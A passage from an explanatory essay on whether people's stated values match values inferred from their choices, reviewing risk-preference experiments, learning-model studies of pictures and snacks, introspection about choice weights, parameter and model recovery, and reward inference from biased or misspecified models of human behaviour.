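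The table shows how often the data differed significantly from what stable preferences allow.

| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Combinations allowed | Earlier experiments rejected | Newer experiments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors in both tasks | Equal shares only | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetrical errors unrelated to preferences, and symmetrical preferences | One-half | 20% | 12% |
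| Symmetrical errors unrelated to preferences | Two-thirds | 9% | 0.5% |
| Symmetrical errors | Three-quarters | 3% | 0% |

The traditional test, in the first row, rejects stable preferences in most experiments. When the two kinds of error are allowed to differ in size, 80 to 90 per cent of experiments are consistent with stable preferences, even under the strongest of the other sets of assumptions.

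In one of the earlier studies, Freeman and colleagues offered people a sure $3 or an 80 per cent chance of $4. When this was a single question, 77 per cent took the sure sum, but when it was one row of a price list, only 55 per cent did. The traditional test counts this difference as a clear inconsistency. The new test does not, because both shares are above half, so answers in the list may simply have been noisier.

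"Consistent with stable preferences" is a weak verdict, however, because half of all possible combinations of shares fall in the region that earns it. With 100 people in each task, a result counts against stability only if the shares lie on opposite sides of 50 per cent and each is more than about 8 points away from it. The invented group above, with shares of 60 and 30 per cent, would only just count against stability under the strongest assumptions, and would be consistent with it under the weaker ones.

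The test also evaluates each experiment separately. Noise can explain the result from Freeman and colleagues only if stated values are noisier than choices, but choices must be the noisier of the two for it to explain a result in which 40 per cent choose the safer option and 20 per cent value it more highly. The test allows both explanations and doesn't check whether they are consistent with each other.

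The test rejects the strongest assumptions in about 65 of 323 experiments, but at the 5 per cent level it should wrongly reject them in at most about 16 on average. Either some people's preferences really changed with the question, or those assumptions are wrong for some of the experiments.

### Linking each person's choices to their stated values

The newer data allow sharper tests because they include both a choice and a stated value from each person. O'Donoghue and colleagues first used each lottery's average stated value to estimate the average preference. When the sure option was worth more than this average, most people should have chosen it, and 64.5 per cent did. When it was worth less, most should have refused it, and only 36.4 per cent chose it. (Some comparisons were between two lotteries, but the same reasoning applies.) Both results fit stable preferences.

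A stricter version looks only at people who were offered almost exactly the value they had stated. Even they should not be expected to split evenly between accepting and refusing, because stated values are noisy. Suppose people value a lottery at $12 on average and one person states $20. Her answer probably includes some error, so her true value is likely to be between $12 and $20, and she should usually take a sure $20. By the same reasoning, someone who states an unusually low value should usually refuse an offer of that amount.

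Of 68,448 pairs of answers, 3,280 met this condition. Where the offer was above the average value, 63.4 per cent took the safer option, as predicted. Where the offer was below the average, 55.1 per cent took the safer option, although fewer than half were predicted to. When the researchers divided these answers into 40 groups by how far the offer was from the average, only 22 were on the predicted side.

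The most powerful test assumes that preferences and errors are all normally distributed. The 424 experiments form 84 groupings. Within each grouping, people stated values for the same comparison but received one of four or six different offers when choosing. The researchers could therefore estimate and compare the average preferences behind the choices and behind the stated values. They rejected equality of the two averages in 65 groupings with one statistical method and 69 with another, or about 80 per cent.

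Neither choices nor stated values consistently implied more aversion to risk. Choices implied more in 54 per cent of groupings by one method and 48 per cent by the other, but the direction varied with the type of comparison. People tended to be more averse to risk in their choices when they compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, and in their stated values when the lottery had three outcomes. Neither pattern dominated when they compared two lotteries. We would not expect this if prices always overweighted the prize.

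The two tests disagree because they use different information. Suppose people's choices imply an average value of $10 for a lottery, while the values they state average $14. Preferences are clearly unstable. But if the experimenter offers a sure $6, most people prefer the lottery in both tasks, and if the offer is $18, most prefer the sure sum in both. The shares lie on opposite sides of 50 per cent only for offers between $10 and $14, so the test on shares will usually miss the difference. With several offers, a researcher can see how the share of people choosing the sure sum rises with the amount. A difference in average preference changes the amount at which that share reaches 50 per cent, whereas symmetrical noise only makes the rise more gradual.

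### A rejection may fall on the noise assumptions

The extra power depends on assuming that everything is normally distributed, and the data give some reason to doubt that. The average and median of a normal distribution are equal, but across the newer data the median stated value was $2.77 above the average, after the researchers adjusted for the different kinds of question. This gap could create a false difference between the two tasks, because the offer at which half of people switch is a median and the model treats it as an average.

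The estimated differences for three-outcome lotteries are much larger than that, about $11 or $16 depending on the method. But in the model, the standard deviation of the values behind people's choices is about $51 for these lotteries, compared with $15 for stated values. If choices respond so little to the amount on offer, the data cannot determine the switching point precisely, and its estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

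Noise may also bias answers. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that errors average out to zero in both tasks, but they cite recent work by Bouchouicha and colleagues and by Shubatt and Yang that does not. In those accounts, people perceive value imprecisely, and the same imprecision produces different biases in different questions. Choices and stated values could then differ on average even if preferences were stable, and the test would wrongly reject stability.

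O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that every rejection may reflect a failure of these supporting assumptions, and they recommend collecting both measures from the same people. In their own data, each person answered only one choice question for each stated value, and without repeated answers, the researchers could not separate random error from real differences between people. They estimate an average correlation of about 0.36 between the values behind people's choices and their stated values, which they treat as a lower limit on the correlation between the underlying preferences. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, as in the risk tasks that Perez and colleagues studied, the correlation corrected for random error would be 0.72, and if both had a reliability of 0.36, it would be 1.

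## When an estimate and a report disagree, which one is wrong?

Random error mostly averages out over enough repetitions. If the estimate and the report still disagree after averaging, the mismatch has some other cause, and a researcher who wants to rely on either one has to decide which to distrust.

Let v be what a snack is truly worth to the student. The estimator turns v into an estimate, f(v), and she turns it into a report, g(v). A faithful measure returns v itself, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. The researcher cannot see v, f or g, and has only one estimate and one report for each snack. A snack with the report r must have the true value g⁻¹(r), meaning the value that g turns into r, so a plot of estimates against reports follows

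estimate = f(g⁻¹(r))

The curve depends only on how f and g combine, and many pairs of f and g give the same curve. In the earlier example, the student's estimates for raisins, pretzels and chocolate were 1, 4 and 9, and her ratings were 1, 2 and 3. Each row of this table accounts for all six numbers.

| Explanation | True values when she rates | True values when she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator squares values and the report is faithful | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
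| The estimator is faithful and the report takes the square root | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 4, 9 |
| The estimator raises values to the power 4/3 and the report to the power 2/3 | 1, 2.8, 5.2 | 1, 2.8, 5.2 |
| Both are faithful and the values changed | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 9 |

We could keep adding rows, because for any rule that turns reports into true values without changing their order, there is always some f that completes the explanation. Asking for prices as well as ratings would add a third measure, but it would also add a third unknown function.

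We can tell which one is wrong by using items whose value v is already known. Suppose the student chooses between tokens that she can redeem for $1, $4 and $9, and also rates them. If the estimator returns 1, 4 and 9 and she reports 1, 2 and 3, the report is wrong, provided that she values money proportionally over that range. But this result may not carry over from tokens to snacks, since the Zurich students priced a card almost correctly and then disagreed about chocolates.

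The functions f and g can stretch or compress the distances between values, but if both rise with v, they cannot change the order. If the student priced raisins above pretzels and then repeatedly chose pretzels, no increasing f and g could explain both results. Either something besides value affected one of the measures, such as the packaging or the price a shop would charge, or the value itself changed.

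A change in value between rating and choice is hard to recognise because it can look like an error in the report or in the estimator. The researcher compares the estimate f(v₂) with the report g(v₁), where v₁ is the value at rating and v₂ is the value at choice. If lunch lowers the value of every snack by the same amount, no mismatch appears, because choices reveal only differences. If the student becomes thirsty and only the salty snacks lose value, the order changes, as it would if her ratings had been careless. If she tires most of her favourites, the plot of estimates against ratings bends, as it would if the estimator compressed high values. To detect such changes, a researcher needs to repeat the reports or the choices at different times, but most experiments collect all the reports first and all the choices afterwards.

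Researchers who find a mismatch still have to interpret it. Three recent studies put the blame in three different places.

### Pictures, faces and a correlation near zero

Waugh, Porth and colleagues (2025) trusted the estimator. In *What do we actually want to experience?*, they inferred how rewarding people found looking at pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and argued that the inferred values capture something people cannot fully report.

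In their first study, 137 students rated the emotion they felt towards each of 176 pictures, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). They then made 160 choices between abstract patterns, and saw a picture after each choice. One pattern led to a pleasant picture 65 per cent of the time and an unpleasant one 15 per cent of the time, while the other had the opposite odds. The patterns swapped odds at points during the task. Half the trials used pictures that the students had already rated. The researchers did not explain the odds or ask anyone to aim for pleasant pictures, and the students chose the better pattern only about 55 per cent of the time.

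The estimator here is a model of learning. The student holds an expected value for each pattern and updates it after seeing a picture:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (value of the picture − old expectation)

If a participant's expectation is 0, her learning rate is 0.2 and she values a pleasant picture at 0.3, her expectation rises to 0.06 after she sees one. The log-odds of choosing one pattern over the other equal the difference between their expected values, multiplied by a consistency parameter. Most studies of learning fix the value of each outcome in advance, for example by treating $5 as five times as rewarding as $1. Waugh and colleagues instead set neutral pictures to zero and estimated one value for pleasant pictures and one for unpleasant ones from the data.

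The inferred values averaged 0.22 for pleasant pictures and −0.63 for unpleasant ones, and the ratings averaged 6.53 and 2.50, so both were in the expected order. But students who rated the two kinds of picture further apart did not tend to have inferred values that were further apart (the correlation between the two differences was −0.003).

In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Waugh and colleagues used only the first 40 trials of each type, in case the pictures had lost their effect later on. The correlation rose to 0.17 (p = 0.049). With 137 people, sampling error can move a correlation by about 0.17 in either direction, so both results are compatible with the same weak correlation of about 0.1.

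In the second study, 136 people (after exclusions) recruited online rated the attractiveness of 250 faces and then chose between patterns that led to more or less attractive ones. The differences in ratings and in inferred values correlated at 0.23 for female faces and 0.21 for male faces, or 0.25 and 0.30 with 40 trials. Within a single level of attractiveness, the only significant correlation in the full analysis was in the wrong direction, at −0.17 for the less attractive female faces.

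Waugh and colleagues use the mild correlation to support their method in two ways. They say that the inferred values' correlation with the ratings is above zero, which "demonstrates their validity", but small enough that the values may contain information the ratings lack. They add that an indirect measure need not be closely linked to what people report. It is hard to say which correlation would have counted against the method, since a high one would have validated it and one near zero in the first study did not lead them to doubt it.

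Their position is still coherent if separate evidence shows that the part of the estimates unrelated to the ratings is value and not error. Their evidence is that inferred values account for choices better than ratings do. In the first study, however, the model with inferred values and the model with ratings were practically tied. The former led by 3.2 points on a score for predicting left-out choices, with a standard error of 8.5. Both were more than 380 points ahead of a model that gave everybody the same fixed values of 1, 0 and −1, so the students' ratings seem to have contained a good deal of information about their choices.

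In the second study, the model based on inferred values outperformed the ratings model by 995 points for female faces and 1,352 for male faces. But because of a coding error, the researchers didn't have the rating of the face shown on each trial, so they used each person's average rating for that category of face instead. The ratings model therefore lacked the information about individual faces that it had about individual items in the first study, where it did as well as the inferred-values model.

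Ratings and inferred values accounted for choices equally well in the first study, but the correlation between them was low, probably in part because it compares people with each other. As with logistic regression, we cannot tell from the choices alone whether one student cares more about the pictures than another or responds more consistently to what she has learned. The model can separate the two only through the limits that the researchers placed on the parameters and the pooling of information across students. Ratings have a similar problem, because some people use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. For these reasons, a correlation across people can be close to zero even if each person's values and ratings agree.

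The fitted parameters in the study's *Supplementary Online Material* suggest that this matters in practice. The consistency parameter for familiar pictures had a standard deviation between students of 0.46 in the full analysis, but only 0.12 with 40 trials. In the shorter analysis, differences in how systematically students chose therefore had to appear mostly as differences in value, which may partly explain why the correlation changed. The inferred value of new pleasant pictures also differed, at 0.32 with 40 trials and 0.11 with 80. The pictures may have become less rewarding during the task, in which case a model that assigned them one value throughout was wrong.

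The ratings may also have measured something other than how much the students wanted to see the pictures. A student can feel sad when she sees a picture and still want to look at it. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people during the task how much they wanted to see the pictures, and that they cannot be certain anything was lost when people put their values into words. The mismatch therefore gives little reason to think the students misreported anything.

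### Snacks whose value may have moved

Zylberberg and colleagues began with a clearer mismatch. In the snack experiment, people chose the item with the higher stated price only 64 per cent of the time. If people simply recall a stable value with some noise, their stated prices should predict their choices about as well as anything can. The researchers compared the stated prices with values inferred from the same person's other choices, excluding repeats of the pair being predicted. The inferred values predicted choices better for 26 of the 30 people.

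An estimator with one adjustable number for each snack might have an unfair advantage over a list of stated prices. To check, the researchers simulated each participant's choices as if the stated prices were that person's true values, with as much randomness as the person had actually shown. The stated prices predicted these simulated choices better than the estimator did, so the procedure did not guarantee the result from the real participants.

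The simulation rules out that the prices were exactly right and the choices merely noisy, but the prices could still have been wrong from the start. If the student's liking for chocolate never changed but she misstated it, values inferred from her choices could also predict better than her price. To distinguish a misreported value from a changed one, the researchers needed evidence about change over time.

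Some of the evidence came from 60 pairs of snacks that each person saw twice. People were more likely to repeat their choice when the two presentations were close together, a clear trend across 1,726 repeated presentations (p < 0.0001). If values were fixed and noise were constant, the rate of repetition would be the same at any interval. But people might have remembered a recent answer and repeated it, which would produce the same trend without any change in value.

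The researchers then tracked the changes with an algorithm they call Reval. Every snack starts at its stated price. After each choice, the chosen snack gains a fixed amount, δ, and the rejected one loses the same amount. Suppose the student priced chocolate at $1.50 and pretzels at $1.20, and then chose pretzels. With δ at $0.18, the average across participants, pretzels rise to $1.38 and chocolate falls to $1.32, so the algorithm now predicts that she will prefer pretzels. A snack she chose the first six times it appeared would then be $1.08 above its stated price, on a scale that ends at $3. In simulated choices by people whose stated prices were true and fixed, the best-fitting δ was close to zero.

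A positive δ is not enough to show that values changed. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that choosing an item makes people like it more, because people who choose between two items they rated equally tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the other lower. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. If the student gives chocolate and pretzels the same rating but actually likes chocolate slightly more, she will probably choose chocolate, and her second ratings will probably favour it too. Her choice revealed an existing preference that the first ratings had missed. Reval could likewise improve on stated prices by gradually correcting ones that were wrong all along.

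The researchers answered this objection by running Reval backwards, from the last trial to the first. The trials came in random order, so if values never changed, the algorithm should have worked equally well in both directions. It fitted the choices better in the true order (p < 0.0001), and they concluded that the values could not have been static. The test rules out static values only if the amount of noise was constant, since people becoming more careful or more tired during the session might also have made the two directions differ. Together with the trend in repeated pairs, it is still good evidence that values changed.

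The backward version also fitted better than the stated prices alone. The researchers got the same result in simulations in which values only drifted, so the better fit doesn't show that the prices were partly wrong from the beginning. They say misreporting, the limited price scale and the change of task may also have contributed. The data can't show how much of the disagreement came from prices that were wrong when stated and how much from prices that had become outdated.

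Response times also support Reval's estimates. The algorithm sets its values from choices alone, yet for most people these values explained more of the variation in response times than stated prices did. Some choices looked difficult because the stated prices were close, but they looked easy based on the updated values, and people had made them quickly.

The participants chose in a brain scanner, and Zylberberg and colleagues also examined the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity tends to follow the value of what a person is considering. Activity there rose with the updated value of the chosen snack, even after the analysis accounted for the snack's stated price. When stated price was analysed alone, its relationship with activity was too weak to survive correction for the many brain locations tested. The same was true of the difference between updated value and stated price, so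 the signal seems to follow the whole updated value and not just the history of choices.

These findings make it less likely that Reval merely detected a habit of picking the same snack again. But they are also what we would expect if the prices had been wrong from the start, because better estimates of a fixed value should also predict response times and brain activity. Only the order of the trials and the timing of the repeated pairs provide direct evidence about whether values changed.

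Zylberberg and colleagues found the same advantage for the true order in food choices collected by Folke and colleagues, but not in data from Sepulveda and colleagues, whose participants alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues suspect that this alternation disturbed people's values in a way that Reval misses. Until someone tests this, it remains possible that the participants in that dataset had fixed values and misreported them.

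Even where values did change, the choices may not have caused the change. The researchers built a version of the drift diffusion model in which each snack's momentary value wanders slowly, and continues from where it stopped when the snack next appears. Choices in this model reflect the current value without altering it. A student might choose a salty snack, for instance, because they had started to crave salt. Simulated choices from the model still gave a positive δ for every participant, and Reval fitted them better in the true order. Slow changes in value could therefore be enough to produce the mismatch. But the model cannot show that the stated prices were accurate, because it assumes that values wander around them and that they are right on average.

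When the reviewer pointed out that other measures of preference would have the same limits, Zylberberg and colleagues renamed the stated prices from "explicit" to "static" values. The new name implies that the problem is how long ago the prices were measured, not that they were measured by asking people.

### Reported reasons for choosing homes and films

For decades, psychologists asked people how much weight they gave each feature of an option, then compared the answers with weights inferred from their judgements or choices. The psychologists often concluded that people had little insight into their own minds. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue that such studies from the 1970s and 1980s relied on an estimator that was wrong for many people.

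The older estimator assumed a *weighted sum*. To value a home, the student would multiply its size by how much she cares about size, do the same for the kitchen, the traffic and so on, and add up the results. But people often take shortcuts. Morris and colleagues allowed for three:

- She may decide on a single feature and ignore the rest.
- She may count several features but give them all equal weight.
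- She may note only which home is better on a feature, without considering by how much.

Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives five alternatives to the weighted sum. In two studies, people made 100 choices between hypothetical homes described by nine features. In a third, people chose between real films described by features such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. After exclusions, each study had between 235 and 251 participants. From each person's choices, the researchers estimated the person's weights and identified which of the six methods fitted best. Participants then reported their own weights and said whether they had used each shortcut.

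The reported and fitted weights agreed closely. The average within-person correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Each correlation compares one person's nine reported weights with that person's nine fitted weights, so it avoids the picture study's problem of comparing units between people.

The weighted sum was the best description for only 40 per cent of people. Earlier researchers had therefore probably mistaken errors in the estimator for errors in the reports. Someone who chose by location alone and said so could have looked mistaken if a regression found small weights on other features. This bias seems to have shaped expectations in the field. When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80.

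Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that when a statistical estimate of how someone judges disagrees with the person's own description, either may be wrong. He gives an example in which the truth was known, because the judgments came from a formula that used seven pieces of information to predict whether applicants would receive a university place. When he analysed the formula's output with the same regression he used for human judges, only five of the seven appeared to matter. By the usual standard, which takes the regression as correct, an accurate report that the formula used all seven would have counted as an overestimate.

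The size of the error in the older studies is less certain. The newer studies also had larger and more representative samples, showed the features in a table, made people wait seven seconds before each choice and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. Any of these differences could have improved the reports themselves. A researcher could isolate the effect of the estimator by fitting a weighted sum to everyone in the new data and measuring how far agreement between the estimates and the reports falls.

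Part of the high agreement also comes from easy cases. A participant who used only one feature gets a perfect correlation by naming it, and about half of the participants in the studies of homes and 15 per cent in the study of films used only one. Without them, the average correlations were still high, at 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

The agreement may also come from how Morris and colleagues combined the reports. They asked for weights in three formats (graded, all-or-nothing, and a single feature) and averaged the answers according to how probable each method was, given the person's choices. The estimator therefore affected how much each version of a person's report counted. The researchers say that other ways of combining the answers gave similar results.

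People were less accurate about their method than about their weights. In the two studies of homes, only 35 and 36 per cent correctly reported their use of all three shortcuts, and in the study of films 47 per cent did. About 17 per cent would be expected to do so by chance. A researcher who chose each person's estimator from that person's account of their method would therefore often choose the wrong one.

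### Do reports add anything to the choices?

High agreement would mean less if people worked out their weights by remembering what they had chosen. Their reports would then be a second estimate from the same choices, and any distortion in the choices would affect both. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited more than 200 observers for each kind of choice. Each observer watched all the choices of one earlier participant, copied them by pressing the same buttons and then reported that person's weights. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned more if their reports were accurate.

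The observers did reasonably well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, but the original participants' averages were higher by 0.17 and 0.25. The participants evidently knew something about their own weights that an attentive observer could not infer from their choices.

This makes the reports harder to dismiss. If the fitted weights were mostly an artefact of the estimator, a participant's private knowledge should not have brought her reports closer to them. But she may have known before the experiment that she hates small homes, rather than learning it by observing her own thoughts. The researchers looked for signs of this, but observers who were demographically similar to the person they watched were no more accurate, and experience of choosing homes or films did not predict accuracy. They consider direct introspection the more plausible explanation but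 do not claim to have proved it.

The lower agreement for films doesn't show whether the reports or the estimates are wrong. People may find it harder to say why they prefer one film to another. But the fitted weights may also be inaccurate, because real films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too, which makes it hard to tell from people's choices which of the two mattered.

Morris and colleagues argue that their figures are lower limits on people's true accuracy because a poor model adds noise, which reduces agreement. That is correct if the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the reports. But if the student cares about the kitchen only when the home is large enough to have guests, neither the models, which count each feature separately, nor the questionnaire, which allows only one weight per feature, can capture that rule. Both would probably give the kitchen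 a moderate weight, so they would agree without describing how she chooses. The researchers' further analyses suggest that features did not interact strongly in this way in their data, but those choices came with a table of every feature of every option, which a choice between raisins and chocolate does not.

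## What do tests on artificial choosers with known values show?

A researcher can write a program that chooses between snacks using values set in advance, then check whether an estimator recovers those values from the program's choices. The same check is impossible with a student, because nobody can look up what raisins are worth to them. An estimator that fails on the program is unlikely to do better on the student. A pass is harder to interpret, because the student may not choose the way the program does.

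### Parameter recovery

Psychologists call this test *parameter recovery*. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe it as simulating data from known parameters, fitting the model to those data, and comparing the recovered parameters with the originals.

Suppose we set the values of raisins at 0, pretzels at 1 and chocolate at 2, and have a program choose by the logit rule. In the long run, it will choose pretzels over raisins 73 per cent of the time, chocolate over pretzels equally often, and chocolate over raisins 88 per cent of the time. In one simulated session with 20 choices per pair, it might make these choices 13, 16 and 18 times, respectively. The averaging step of the cyclic estimator then puts pretzels at 0.68 and chocolate at 2.13. Over a thousand simulated sessions, the average of the recovered values would show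 whether the estimator is biased, and their spread would show how far the estimates from a single session can be from the true values.

Wilson and Collins illustrate the method with a simulated gambler who plays two slot machines 1,000 times. One machine pays out on 20 per cent of plays and the other on 80 per cent. The gambler learns an expected value for each machine, much as the students in the picture study were assumed to learn about patterns. The model has two parameters, a learning rate and a consistency parameter. Across 1,000 simulated gamblers, the recovered parameters agreed fairly well with the true ones, but the consistency parameter was recoverable only within a certain range, because beyond some point more consistent gamblers all behave in nearly the same way.

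Snack choices have the same problem. If chocolate is worth 4 more than raisins, the program will choose chocolate on all 20 trials in about 70 per cent of sessions. If the gap is 5, it will do so in about 87 per cent. Most sessions therefore look identical in the two cases. For this reason, Wilson and Collins recommend simulating parameters in the range that real data produce, and plotting the recovered values instead of relying on a single correlation. They also suggest checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with each other when the true ones did not, which would mean that the model is trading one parameter off against another.

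Such a test can expose programming errors and experiments with too few trials. But the simulated choices come from the same model the estimator assumes. Wilson and Collins warn that even a successful recovery of the known values is a best-case scenario, since real minds are probably more complicated than any model of them. The proof that the cyclic estimator converges on the true values also assumes that choices follow the estimator's model.

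A small departure from the model can distort the estimates. Suppose our program also adds 1 to the value of whichever snack is on the left, and each snack appears on the left half the time. It now takes pretzels over raisins 88 per cent of the time when pretzels are on the left but only 50 per cent when they are on the right, or 69 per cent overall. An estimator that ignores sides will put pretzels at 0.82 and chocolate at 1.65, even with unlimited data. These estimates are still evenly spaced, but they are too close together, so the program's choices appear to depend less on the snacks than they do. Wilson and Collins found a similar effect with simulated gamblers who favoured one machine, and recovered the learning rate and the consistency parameter much more accurately once the fitted model allowed for the preference. A recovery test that used only unbiased gamblers would not have revealed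 the problem.

### Model recovery

Researchers rarely know which decision rule a person follows, so they often fit several and keep the one that fits best. *Model recovery* tests whether this procedure picks the right rule when the researcher knows the answer.

Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of gambler playing slot machines. One played at random, one stayed with a machine after a win and switched after a loss, one learned the machines' values, one tended to repeat recent choices, and one combined learning with repetition. The researchers fitted all five models to each simulated dataset, with a penalty for extra parameters, and repeated the process 100 times. When the gamblers' choices were fairly noisy, this method always identified the random gamblers correctly, but it identified those that combined learning with repetition only 30 per cent of the time.

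These figures could mislead someone with real data, who knows which model fitted best but not which one produced the choices. If all five kinds of gambler are equally common and the random model fits best, the probability that the gambler played at random is only 54 per cent, because the random model also fitted best for roughly 85 of the 400 datasets from the other four kinds. If the combined model fits best, it is likewise the right one 97 per cent of the time, because it rarely fits best for any other kind of gambler. The models were much easier to tell apart when the simulated gamblers were less noisy.

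Such a comparison can only identify the best of the models included in it. Wilson and Collins call this the elephant in the room, because there are infinitely many other models. The simulated control in the snack study was meant to test only the possibility that stated prices were true and fixed.

### Simulated people with the wrong biases

In machine learning, *reward* usually means what a person is trying to obtain, and *inverse reinforcement learning* means working out that reward from behaviour. Most methods for doing this assume that people choose well apart from random noise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined what happens when that assumption is wrong.

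Chan and colleagues simulated people whose rewards and biases they had set themselves, and they explain why they did not use volunteers. Real people have several biases at once, and an experimenter cannot assign them one. More importantly, scoring an inference would require knowing the volunteers' true rewards. The experimenters would have to work these out from behaviour or reports, and if they were wrong about the biases affecting either, they would never find out.

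Each simulated person moved around a small world with ten situations and two actions in each. An action led to one of two next situations, with fixed probabilities. Leaving any of three particular situations produced a reward. Each of these rewards could take one of four levels, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sets of rewards. A rational person values each action by adding its immediate reward to the slightly discounted value of the situation it leads to, then takes the best action. Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by altering one part of this calculation at a time.

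| Bias | What changes in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Noise | The person usually takes better actions, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Outcomes seem more certain, or less certain, than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem too likely |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses feel less than proportionally large, and losses may count for more |
| Extremal bias | The most intense moment matters more than the total |
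| Short-sightedness (three versions) | Later rewards count for too little or not at all |

An observer then watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated how probable each of the 64 sets of rewards was. The score was the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true set. If all 64 are equally likely at the start, an observer who ignores the behaviour scores 4.16. One who gives the true set a probability of a half scores 0.69, but one who gives it one in a thousand scores 6.9, so a bad inference can score worse than no inference.

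Chan and colleagues report that when the observer treated people's biases as random noise, the results could be worse than keeping the starting probabilities. In their example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to take account of a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes foresight and a little noise concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one. Watching the person do it again strengthens the error, whereas random mistakes would tend to cancel out.

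The observer did not always need an exact model of the chooser's bias. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than treating the chooser's errors as random noise. Even assuming the wrong version of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

When the observer knew both the type and the strength of the bias, it was easier to infer the rewards of some biased choosers than those of rational ones. With 30 steps of behaviour, this was true of every bias except prospect bias for at least one strength. In a driving simulation, the observer watched a driver merge into traffic and had to infer which of four sets of rewards the driver had. Ignoring the behaviour gives a log loss of 1.39. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave 1.38, so the observer learned almost nothing, but watching one who planned three steps ahead gave 0.69. The far-sighted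 driver merged between the same two cars whatever their rewards were, while the short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference.

Snack choices have to be inconsistent for much the same reason. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some cases, rewards can be identified completely from noisy choices but not at all from rational ones.

Biases helped observers who had been given the correct model of the chooser. No one can give an observer the correct model of a real student, so this result doesn't show that people's biases will help in practice. An observer who doesn't know the correct model can also use a wrong one and get worse estimates.

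### How much damage does a slightly wrong model do?

Every model of people is wrong to some degree, so a researcher needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. The proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this contrived and unlikely in practice.

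Their encouraging result is an upper limit on the error:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's predicted choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, and is zero if they match. The number c measures how sharply the choices distinguish one set of rewards from another. The result holds if c is above zero for both the model and the person. Roughly, this means making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

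The limit can be loose for snack choices. With the logit rule and two snacks, c cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is the most extreme choice probability the researcher allows for. If the values may differ by as much as 4, p is 98.2 per cent, c is about 0.018 and 2/c is about 113. If the model predicts that a student will take chocolate 70 per cent of the time and she really takes it 73 per cent, the divergence is 0.0022, so the estimated difference in value could be wrong by up to about 0.5. The actual error would be 0.15. The guarantee is still useful because the limit shrinks as the model improves. In tests with simulated biases and with recordings of people playing a moon-landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the rewards.

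But the condition applies to how the person really chooses, and checking it would require knowing how her choices change with her values. The result also doesn't protect against large errors in the model. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference (2021)* studies an observer who is wrong about which options a person could consider. If a shopper had no way to judge a cheaper package on its merits and bought the flashier one, an observer who didn't know she lacked that information would infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by her true rewards, of the options the observer thinks she had, and the observer shifts strongly towards the opposite rewards.

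*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that, with enough data, an observer who assumes people are noisily rational will identify the best actions only if people take their best actions more often than any others. A student whose appetite swings may break this condition. In the earlier example, she usually picked chocolate although raisins were worth more to her on average.

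An estimator can have the wrong model without its output showing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions (2025)* points out that the inferred reward remains well defined when people do not choose as the model assumes, but it may not be their own. Collecting more data would then give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* offers some practical encouragement, citing several studies in which inference improved once researchers modelled how people fall short of their own goals.

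### A perfect fit with the wrong values

Values can be wrong even when the model of choice is right and the fit is perfect. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this with what they call a trivial estimator, which sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For a single choice between snacks, this is just the logit rule. The trouble starts when choices have later consequences, because the estimator then returns

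true reward + discounted value of where the action leads − value of the current situation

Suppose a student often turns down chocolate in the afternoon because she is saving her appetite for a good dinner. The trivial estimator assigns a high reward to the refusal itself. It reproduces her behaviour exactly as long as dinner is coming. If someone cancels dinner, she will start eating the chocolate, but the estimator will predict that she keeps refusing it.

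Economists and machine learning researchers have found several ways around this. One is to assume that the reward of a particular action is known in every situation, which determines the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though they will still fit the behaviour perfectly. Another way is to observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. For example, comparing the student's choices on afternoons with and without a dinner to look forward to would separate her liking for chocolate from her plans for the evening.

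When researchers know the reward, they can also use behaviour to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. The researchers treated a win as worth 1 and a loss as worth 0, so they could use the players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

### The same behaviour, opposite values

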